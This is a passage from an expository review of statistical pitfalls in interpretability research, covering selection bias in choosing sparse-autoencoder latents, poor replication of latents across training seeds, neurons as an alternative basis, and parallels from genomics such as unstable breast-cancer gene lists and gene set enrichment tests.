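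The usual remedy is to tune and test on separate prompts. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, searches over layers and strengths on a validation set. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering and sycophancy, splits its questions into halves for tuning and testing, and keeps both orderings of a question in the same half. Even so, only 85% to 88% of the test questions had played no part in tuning. Some studies also use separate prompts to choose latents and to test their effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 others for interventions.

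Automatic interpretation has the same weakness if a judge scores a description on the same passages a language model used to write it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses different passages for writing and scoring. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a model writes the description from 15 passages, and a judge predicts which of 14 others activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, and few of those will activate a sparse latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, so a judge that always answered "none" would score about 71%.

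Held-out passages can also be too similar to the ones used to write the description. Many evaluations rely heavily on the passages that activate a latent most strongly, because testing hundreds of ordinary ones would be expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that this introduces bias. A description that fits the strongest passages may fail on weaker ones, and testing it on a few more of the strongest won't reveal that failure.

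Deciding when to stop an experiment is a less obvious kind of selection. If a researcher checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false positive rate is about 14%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes using confidence sequences for experiments that intervene on a model. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at each moment of the experiment, with a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the results and stop at any time. These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, although the more efficient of Asiaee's two versions needed 10 to 30 times fewer measurements than the simpler one.

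### Choosing classifiers on validation data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) designed its comparison with this problem in mind. Its 113 tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, the researchers ran the model Gemma-2-9B on the texts and recorded its activations on the last token.

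Kantamneni and colleagues used contrastive selection to choose the latents for their SAE classifiers. They took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes in the training texts, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that used the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect classification gives 1.

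With so many classifiers, some would do well on any given set of texts by luck. The group therefore chose a classifier as a practitioner would have to, before seeing the test data. They picked the standard method with the highest AUC on validation texts and recorded its AUC on separate test texts. Then they repeated the process with the SAE classifiers added to the options, an approach they call the "quiver of arrows".

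Adding options cannot lower the best validation score, but it can lower the test score if a new option wins by luck. With plenty of training data, an SAE classifier had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The SAE classifiers brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other.

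In two other settings, the validation texts no longer resembled the test texts, so the group used a different design and compared a single SAE classifier with logistic regression on the raw activations. In the first setting, they gave some of the training and validation texts the wrong labels, and the SAE classifier had no advantage. In the second, they altered the test texts, for instance by translating them, and the SAE classifier often did worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

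The study has two flaws, which would bias its results in opposite directions. Kantamneni and colleagues used test results to decide which SAEs and how many latents to use in the main experiments. They admit to this slight leak, which would favour the SAEs and so makes the negative result more convincing. But they also used layer 20 for every task because the standard methods did best there. A reader commenting on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the blog post about the study, objected that a few latents might capture a concept well at some other layer. The standard methods would suffer less from a bad layer because they can combine many weak signals. Using the validation data to choose a layer separately for each method would settle this.

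Careful data splitting did not protect the group from weak baselines. When they let the SAE classifiers use each latent's maximum over the whole text, the share of tasks in which an SAE classifier won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. After the group added a standard method that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In the blog post, Kantamneni and Engels say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked harder on the baselines.

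### Selection bias that larger samples cannot remove

New texts remove the winner's curse because their noise is independent of the noise that affected the original selection. But if a measurement is wrong in the same way every time, choosing the highest scores favours the latents with the largest errors, and adding more texts doesn't remove those errors. In Zou and colleagues' formula, this kind of error corresponds to the confounding term, which grows with sample size as fast as the genetic term.

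Suppose that 1,000 descriptions of latents are all 70% accurate, but a judge model consistently overrates some and underrates others, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring description will appear to be about 86% accurate, and it will still appear so if the same judge scores it on a million new texts. A second judge would score it at about 70% if its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, but two language models trained on similar text may well share some errors.

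*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large such a bias can be in refugee resettlement. Some governments use predictive models to decide which city each refugee should move to, and researchers have used similar models to estimate how many more refugees find work as a result. In a simulation where no way of assigning refugees could beat a random one, the standard evaluation still produced an estimated employment gain of around 60%. Training a second model on separate data to evaluate the assignments does not fully remove the bias. If both models overrate the same matches between refugees and cities, the first will choose those matches and the second will overestimate their benefit. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited data.

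The way researchers construct a test can also introduce a constant error. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, stores tests in which a judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit a description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that each activating passage is a 17-token window centred on the latent's strongest activation, so its ninth token is marked. In the other passages, the ninth token is almost never marked. A rule that ignored the description and checked only whether the ninth token was marked scored higher than the language models whose results the site had stored. Adding more passages cut the same way would not have corrected this error, because the rule would have succeeded on those too. On passages without this clue, one scorer got 0.331 with the real description and 0.013 with a shuffled one, so descriptions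 do carry information that helps a scorer when the clue is missing.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Scientists often try to replace a complicated system with a few variables that predict their own future. A model that represents every state as zero predicts its own future perfectly, since its next value is always zero. This model passed the standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, even though the test used data that had not been used to fit it. It failed every time it was also checked for whether it could reproduce measurable properties of the original system.

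Interventions are open to the same kind of error. One way to choose important latents is to remove each in turn and keep those whose removal changes the model's output most. But some models have a few enormous activation values that dominate the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in such models, this method often selects latents that mainly reproduce the dominant direction, and that the selected latents change with the random seed used in training. Handling that direction separately made the top latents more reproducible.

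## Whether the same genes or features turn up again

Two studies can avoid all the mistakes described so far and still report different variables. In the early 2000s, several research groups looked for genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicts how the patient will fare. Their lists predicted well but had few genes in common. One group listed 456 genes and another listed 231, and 17 genes were on both lists. A third group's list shared only two genes with the first.

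### Many equally good lists

These groups had used different chips, patients and analyses, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled out these explanations by applying one method to one dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes. The data came from the study in which van 't Veer and colleagues derived a well-known 70-gene signature.

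Ein-Dor's group repeatedly picked 77 of the 96 patients and listed the 70 genes that correlated best with whether the cancer spread within five years. Any two sets of 77 share at least 58 patients, yet on average only 33.7 of the 70 genes appeared on both lists. When the group drew patients with replacement, to imitate independent samples, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes, compared with about 0.8 expected by chance.

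The reason is that many genes are about equally informative. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 1,234 genes correlated with the outcome. The significant correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and estimates from 77 patients have a typical error of about 0.1. If one gene has a true correlation of 0.40 and another 0.36, and their errors are independent, the weaker gene will rank higher in 39% of studies.

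An invented example shows why prediction doesn't suffer. Let the rate of cell division have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and let 1,000 genes each have a correlation of 0.5 with cell division but nothing else in common. Every gene then has the same true correlation with the outcome, 0.3, so noise alone decides which 70 come out on top. Two studies will agree on 70 × 70/1,000 = 4.9 genes on average. But any two of the genes have a correlation of $\rho = 0.25$, and the averages of two separate sets of $m$ genes have a correlation of

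$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

which is 0.96 for 70 genes. Two lists without a single gene in common would therefore rank the patients almost identically.

Ein-Dor's group saw this in the real data. They built classifiers from the genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on, and found seven that did as well as the one built from the top 70. With only 19 patients in the test set, though, a weaker classifier can match the best one by luck. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) provides better evidence from 1,372 breast cancer samples. With 300 samples per signature, independently developed signatures made the same prediction for about 95% of patients. Even with 600 samples, they shared only about 17% of their genes.

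Ein-Dor's group found the same 17% with 77 patients, so their way of imitating independent samples was probably too optimistic. Their samples all came from the same 96 people and so shared the same chance patterns. Kim's data came from eight studies, which may also have lowered the overlap.

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006) that two breast cancer gene lists would typically overlap by half only if each study had several thousand patients. Error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many patients, or 7,700 instead of 77.

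An unstable list can still help predict outcomes but is a poor guide to causes. Ein-Dor's group warned against treating the top 70 genes as the main targets for new drugs. In their data, the cancer gene NRAS ranked only 260th, and IL-6, which helps tumour cells survive, ranked 502nd.

Latents can have the same problem. If dozens of them respond to coffee, two researchers using the same SAE on different texts may each report a different "coffee latent".

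### Ranking by fold change or by p-value

Early microarrays, chips that measure thousands of genes at once, also seemed unreliable. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* recounts that one group measured identical RNA on three commercial platforms and found only four genes that all three identified. Two stem cell studies used the same type of chip and similar designs. Each identified about 200 genes, but only six were the same. All of these studies ranked genes by the p-value from a simple t-test.

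The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, led by the US Food and Drug Administration, investigated whether the chips were at fault. According to *Reproducibility of microarray data*, the project measured four RNA samples on seven microarray platforms, usually at three sites per platform and five times per site. Different sites agreed best when they ranked genes by fold change. *Investigation of reproducibility of differentially expressed genes in DNA microarrays* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2009) reports that fold change was also more reproducible than p-values from simple t-tests in a MAQC study of rats.

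With three samples per group, the standard deviation estimated for a t-test is typically off by about a third, which changes how the genes rank. Fold change doesn't use this estimate. The project recommended combining the two, and *Discovery of Molecular Mechanisms of Traditional Chinese Medicinal Formula Si-Wu-Tang* did so by discarding genes with a p-value above 0.05 and ranking the rest by fold change.

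A reproducible gene list can still be inaccurate, since sorting genes alphabetically would give every laboratory the same list. The main MAQC experiment also measured the same RNA repeatedly, so it could not show how well fold change works for genes whose expression varies a lot between people. *Evaluating methods for ranking differentially expressed genes* notes that the project left out many existing methods. The moderated t-statistic in limma is another remedy for unreliable variance estimates.

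For latents, the choice of ranking measure matters more when comparing five fine-tuned models with five others than with thousands of independent texts. With that many texts, ranking by either measure should give a fairly stable list.

### The same data, a different dictionary

Ein-Dor's group could count the genes that two lists shared because a gene such as ESR1, which encodes an oestrogen receptor, is the same gene in every laboratory. Training creates an SAE's latents and puts them in an arbitrary order, so latent 12,314 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 12,314 in another. Before asking whether a latent replicates, a researcher has to decide which latent in the second SAE to compare it with.

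Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

To match the latents, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. For example, let latents A1 and A2 have these similarities with B1 and B2:

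| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 because their similarities add up to more (0.80 + 0.85) than those of A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 (0.90 + 0.10). In practice, matching each latent to its nearest one gave almost the same results.

Paulo and Belrose did this twice, once with the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent is active, and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no partner in any of the other eight.

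Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test, above the average of 0.72. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A single training run can evidently miss patterns that people would find meaningful.

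SAEs agreed less when their dictionaries were larger and more when they were trained for longer. SAEs that penalise the total size of the activations agreed more than those that keep only the $k$ largest. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement between small SAEs of the first type on GPT-2.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

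Removing the stable latents harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and 39% of their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for the stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable latents are often different descriptions of the same thing. In three dimensions, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn

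$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2), \quad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2).$$

No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the usual threshold nothing has replicated, even though both sets cover exactly the same space. In the real SAEs, the space covered by one run's unstable latents also fitted other runs' unstable latents well. This resembles the breast cancer lists, where different genes carried the same joint information. But the unstable latents covered roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two spaces that large will overlap substantially by chance.

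### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries can also divide concepts at different levels of detail. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For example, Anthropic found one latent for San Francisco in a smaller SAE and eleven in a larger one.

Splitting can hide a real difference. For example, a latent might be active in 10% of texts in one group and 14% in the other. With 1,000 texts per group, the difference is 2.8 standard errors. If a larger dictionary divides those texts equally among eleven latents, each latent's difference is only 0.8 standard errors, and none will pass even an uncorrected test.

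Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a general latent for words that start with L, which may be inactive on "lion" because a specific latent for "lion" is active instead. Sparsity encourages this. Let $l$ and $n$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with L" and "lion", and let the model represent the word "lion" as $l + n$. Two separate latents would need a total activation of 2, while a single latent with the direction $(l+n)/\sqrt2$ reproduces the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the combined latent, as does a limit on the number of active latents.

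The L latent is then inactive on some words that fit its label, such as "lion". If one set of texts has 100 words starting with L, 60 of them "lion", and another set has 50, none of them "lion", the latent will be active 40 times in the first set and 50 times in the second. Contrastive selection would therefore get the direction of the difference wrong. With a second dictionary that doesn't have the absorption, it would get the direction right, and the two results would look like a failed replication.

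Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in the SAEs they trained on Pythia, though researchers had mostly used the available test on SAEs for a different part of the model. They don't think absorption is the main reason SAEs with different seeds learn different features.

### Dictionaries tested against a known answer

When two dictionaries disagree, at least one of them doesn't contain the complete set of the model's features, if such a set exists. Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, but Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly frozen dictionaries were described earlier, also built artificial data with known features.

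They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

In the more realistic version, some features were active in 6% of data points and others in only about 3 in a million. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

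Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the same three types recovered almost nothing in a second version where every feature was equally common, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A good reconstruction is possible without the right features because 3,200 directions are so crowded in 100 dimensions that many different combinations of 20 come close to the same point.

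Real features may be less crowded than this, or related to each other in ways that make them easier to find, so the 7% to 9% doesn't carry over to language models. But the test shows that researchers can't use explained variance to judge whether a dictionary is right. Agreement between seeds may not be a reliable test either. In the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, TopK dictionaries agreed less than the older penalised type, which Korznikov and colleagues did not include in this test.

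### Neurons as fixed variables

One way to avoid unstable dictionaries is to use the model's own neurons, the units inside its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Once the model is trained, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the same unit for everyone who studies it.

Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

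In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, and now thinks it showed ordinary generalisation. Many neurons that look mixed started by detecting one pattern and came to detect related ones too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

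Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activity. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single function, so they are only a rough guide.

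Two other studies test parts of this case more directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also found that a judge model, given a neuron's description, could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.

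In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

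There are also reasons for caution. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token falls from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold, so larger models leave more to interpret on each token. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Many SAEs work on this vector, where neurons don't directly replace them.

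The fixed identity of neurons is useful for replication, even if some neurons are hard to interpret. Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model with its original don't need to train a shared dictionary, because both models have the same neurons in the same places. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare models neuron by neuron to find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. This advantage is limited to models in the same family, because retraining the model from a new seed would produce neurons in a different order, and perhaps different neurons.

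Rankings can also be unstable when identities are fixed, as with the breast cancer genes. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons. If many neurons contribute similar amounts, two studies could still report different neurons.

### What it means for a latent to replicate

Geneticists test the same variant again in new people. For a latent in a new dictionary, "the same" could mean that it has the same direction, is active on the same texts, or has the same effect on the model. Two latents can match in one of these ways but not another, as in the "lion" example. Suppose that one dictionary has separate latents for "starts with L" and "lion", and that in another the "lion" latent has absorbed "starts with L", so the "starts with L" latent is not active on the word "lion".

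| Latent | Similarity of directions | Activations | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with L" | 1 | Second version is inactive on "lion" | Same |
| "Lion" | 0.71 | Same | Second version also promotes words starting with L |

The L latent replicates perfectly when judged by its direction, but not when judged by its activations. The lion latent only just passes the usual threshold of 0.7 and is active on exactly the same words, but steering with it has a different effect.

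The right criterion for matching latents depends on the claim. If the claim is that a latent detects insincere praise, its counterpart should be active on the same texts. This criterion also works between different models, whose activation spaces have no common axes. If the claim is that the latent makes a model flatter people, its counterpart should have the same effect when strengthened or removed. Comparing the latents' directions takes the least computation, but it gives only indirect evidence for either claim. A claim about texts, for example that one chatbot flatters users more than another, doesn't require any latent to recur.

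Finding a latent's counterpart in a second dictionary means picking the best match from thousands of candidates, so the match can look good by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the match on one set of texts and measure the agreement on another. Doing the same for random latents of similar frequency also helps, because it shows how good a match usually is.

A few SAEs are enough to check whether a latent recurs, because most latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared either almost always or almost never. If an SAE is retrained four times, a latent with a 95% chance of reappearing each time will turn up in all four new SAEs 81% of the time. A latent with a 5% chance will turn up in three or more about once in 2,000 times. A latent that appears in all five SAEs may still be an artefact of the training method, like the latents crosscoders produced in several pairs of models that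 falsely appeared to be "chat-only".

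## How gene set enrichment tests work and where they mislead

Studies whose top-ranked genes barely overlap can still point to the same biological process. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, compared two lung cancer studies, one of 62 patients in Boston and one of 86 in Michigan. Only 12 genes were on both studies' lists of the 100 genes most closely linked to poor outcomes. The researchers then tested groups of genes that biologists had already defined, for example by function. At a false discovery rate of 25%, eight of these gene sets were linked to poor outcomes in Boston and 11 in Michigan, and five of the eight were identical or related to sets from Michigan. This agreement is much better than 12 genes out of 100, though it is looser than it sounds because the threshold was lenient and the researchers decided for themselves which sets were related.

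Gene set enrichment tests also make results easier to interpret, because they can reduce a list of 300 gene names to a summary like "these genes are mostly involved in cell division." The sets usually come from public databases such as the Gene Ontology, which groups genes by what they do and where in the cell they do it.

### Counting the overlap

The simplest test, over-representation analysis, counts how many genes a list shares with a set and compares this with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose there are $N$ genes in total, $K$ of them in the set, and a researcher draws a list of $n$ genes at random. The probability of an overlap of at least $k$ comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

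$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Each term counts the lists that contain exactly $i$ genes from the set and divides by the number of possible lists.

Suppose a laboratory finds 300 differentially expressed genes, and nine of them belong to a set of 200. Humans have about 20,000 genes, so a random list of 300 would contain on average 300 × 200/20,000 = 3 genes from the set. But only 8,000 genes are active in the tissue, so the other 12,000 could not have made the list. Of the 200 genes in the set, 180 are active.

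| Background | Genes | Genes in the set | Expected overlap | Observed overlap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All genes | 20,000 | 200 | 3 | 9 | 0.003 |
| Genes active in the tissue | 8,000 | 180 | 6.75 | 9 | 0.23 |

The background set is the list of all genes that could have been selected. For example, a study might select 300 genes from those active in a tissue that uses 90% of the genes in a particular set but only 40% of all genes. If the background is all genes, the overlap between the selected genes and the set looks three times as large as expected, mainly because the set is active in this tissue. Even a random sample of 300 active genes would overlap with the set more than expected. When the background includes only the active genes, the overlap is unremarkable.

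### Backgrounds in published papers

This mistake is very common. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 186 open-access articles from 2019, which contained 235 enrichment analyses. Of the 197 that used over-representation, only eight (4%) described an appropriate background. Most didn't define one, and a few named an unsuitable one, such as the whole genome. Of the 221 analyses that included a statistical test, only 119 reported correcting for the number of sets they tested. Overall, 15% of the 235 analyses were free of major problems.

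Some of the articles that didn't mention a background may have used the right one, so the true figure could be higher than 4%. Many of the articles came from lower-ranked journals, but this probably matters little. In a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, the group found almost no relation between an analysis's quality score and the journal's rank or the article's citations.

To see how much the background matters, the group reanalysed seven gene expression datasets twice, once with the detected genes as background and once with the whole gene catalogue. In one dataset, which compared liver cells grown with normal and high levels of sugar, the experiment detected 15,635 of 39,297 catalogued genes. Across the seven datasets, an average of only 44% of the gene sets that were significant in at least one analysis were significant in both. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research*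 describes a test of one list of 729 genes against four backgrounds, in which poor choices of background produced false categories and missed important pathways.

Software sometimes changes the background without notifying the user. According to *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (2024), the popular program clusterProfiler dropped every gene that belonged to none of the sets in use, which made the remaining enrichments look weaker. Wijesooriya's group had used clusterProfiler in their comparison, so their figure of 44% may be somewhat inaccurate. Newer tools can prevent the most basic error by requiring users to supply a background, as *paraORA* (2026) does.

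### A running sum over the whole ranking

Over-representation analysis also needs a cut-off for which genes make the list, and it can miss small changes that many genes share. For example, the genes for oxidative phosphorylation (how cells use oxygen to release energy) are on average only 20% less active in muscle from people with diabetes than in muscle from healthy people. An overlap test on these data gave a p-value of 0.08, while gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), which Subramanian's group developed, gave 0.008.

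GSEA uses the whole ranking. Let $r_j$ be the score of the $j$th gene, for instance its correlation with the disease, and let $S$ be a set of $m$ genes out of $N$. The method goes down the ranking from the top and keeps a running sum. Each gene in the set raises the sum by

$$\frac{|r_j|}{\sum_{g_k \in S} |r_k|}$$

and every other gene lowers it by $1/(N-m)$. The sum starts and ends at zero. Its largest distance from zero on the way is the enrichment score.

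Suppose we rank ten genes, four of which are in the set. The absolute values of those four genes' scores add up to 5, so the one with a score of 2.0 raises the running sum by 2.0/5 = 0.40. Each of the six other genes lowers it by 1/6, or about 0.17.

| Rank | Score | In the set? | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | yes | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.5 | yes | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.2 | no | −0.17 | 0.53 |
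| 4 | 1.0 | yes | +0.20 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.7 | no | −0.17 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.2 | no | −0.17 | 0.40 |
| 7 | −0.1 | no | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| 8 | −0.5 | yes | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| 9 | −0.9 | no | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | −1.4 | no | −0.17 | 0 |

The sum peaks at 0.73 at the fourth gene, and this peak is the enrichment score. The set's members up to that point, ranked 1, 2 and 4, form the "leading edge", the part of the set responsible for the result.

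In an earlier version of GSEA, every gene in the set raised the sum by the same amount. This gave high scores to sets whose genes clustered in the middle of the ranking, where genes barely differ between the groups. In a comparison of cells from men and women, one such set had a p-value of 0.023 with equal steps and 0.54 with weighted steps.

### Shuffling genes or shuffling samples

To judge whether a score of 0.73 is high, we need to know what scores would arise by chance. We can estimate this by shuffling the genes, which means drawing random sets of the same size. There are 210 ways to choose four genes out of ten. If we use equal steps to make the calculation easier by hand, our set scores 0.58, and 31 of the 210 possible sets score at least as high, so the p-value is 31/210, or about 0.15.

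The other approach, which GSEA normally uses, is to shuffle the samples. The researcher reassigns the labels "patient" and "healthy" at random, ranks the genes again and recalculates the score for the same set. GSEA also divides each set's score by the average score that set gets after shuffling, so that researchers can compare different sets.

*Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) explains why it matters whether a test shuffles samples or genes. A p-value describes what would happen if someone repeated the experiment. Shuffling samples imitates a repetition with new patients and the same genes, which is how biologists normally repeat an experiment, while shuffling genes imitates one with new genes and the same patients. Shuffling genes also treats every gene as an independent observation, so an experiment with 20 patients seems to have a sample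 size of thousands. The developers of one gene-shuffling method even said that it could produce meaningful results without any replication. A researcher who compares one fine-tuned model with its original could make the same mistake by shuffling latents. The p-value might be tiny, but it would not show what would happen if the researcher repeated the fine-tuning.

Goeman and Bühlmann also distinguish two null hypotheses. In a self-contained test, the null hypothesis is that no gene in the set differs between the groups. In a competitive test, it is that genes in the set differ no more often than other genes. Suppose 40% of all genes differ between a tumour and healthy tissue, and so do 40% of the genes in some set. A self-contained test should reject its null hypothesis because many genes in the set differ, but a competitive test should not, because other genes differ just as often.

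They prefer self-contained tests based on shuffled samples, which give valid p-values and, for a set of one gene, the same answer as an ordinary test of that gene. But they acknowledge that these tests can be too powerful. In a comparison of cancer with normal tissue, nearly every set contains some genes that differ, so nearly every set may be significant. The competitive question, whether genes in the set differ more than other genes do, is often more interesting but harder to test properly. GSEA is a hybrid, since its score compares the set with other genes but its p-value comes from shuffled samples. Shuffling the samples removes all differences between the groups, so the null hypothesis is that no gene differs, whether in the set or outside it.

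### Correlation within a set

Shuffling genes gives misleading results because the expression levels of genes with related functions tend to rise and fall together. If one gene in a set looks different by chance, many of the others will too. Goeman and Bühlmann measured the effect by simulating 20 people in two groups and 10,000 genes in sets of 100, with no gene truly differing between the groups. They varied the correlation between genes in the same set and applied the hypergeometric test, which is equivalent to shuffling genes.

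| Correlation within sets | False positives at a threshold of 0.01 | False positives at a threshold of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.0001, the test produced about 330 times as many false positives as it should have. The error is worst at strict thresholds, which researchers need when they test thousands of sets.

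The design effect for tokens in one document also applies to genes in a set. If a set has $m$ genes and the average correlation between their scores is $\rho$, the variance of their mean is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent genes. Even a small correlation matters in a large set. With 100 genes and an average correlation of 0.05, the variance is 5.95 times as large.

CAMERA, a program that comes with limma, puts this factor into a competitive test. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives its statistic, which we can write as

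$$t = \frac{\bar z_{\text{in}} - \bar z_{\text{out}}}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (m-1)\bar\rho}{m} + \dfrac{1}{N-m}}}$$

Here $\bar z_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar z_{\text{out}}$ are the average scores of genes inside and outside the set, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation within the set. CAMERA can estimate $\bar\rho$ after removing the difference between the groups from each gene's values, so that a set whose genes all respond to the disease doesn't seem correlated for that reason alone.

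Suppose that 100 of 10,000 genes have an average score 0.3 higher than the rest, with a standard deviation of 1. If the genes were independent, $t$ would be 3.0 and the p-value 0.003. With a correlation of 0.05 between them, $t$ falls to 1.2 and the p-value rises to 0.22.

The correction has weaknesses. CAMERA assumes that genes outside the set are uncorrelated. According to *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression*, it also assumes that all genes in a set have the same variance, which is untrue of most sets. Many researchers don't estimate the correlation. *Transcriptional signatures of participant-derived neural progenitor cells and neurons* used the program's default of 0.01, which would give a p-value of 0.03 in the example above. Trying several values is safer, as *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* (2026) did with 0.01 and 0.05. Shuffling samples avoids these assumptions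 but works poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group, because there are too few ways to rearrange the labels.

### Long genes and overlapping sets

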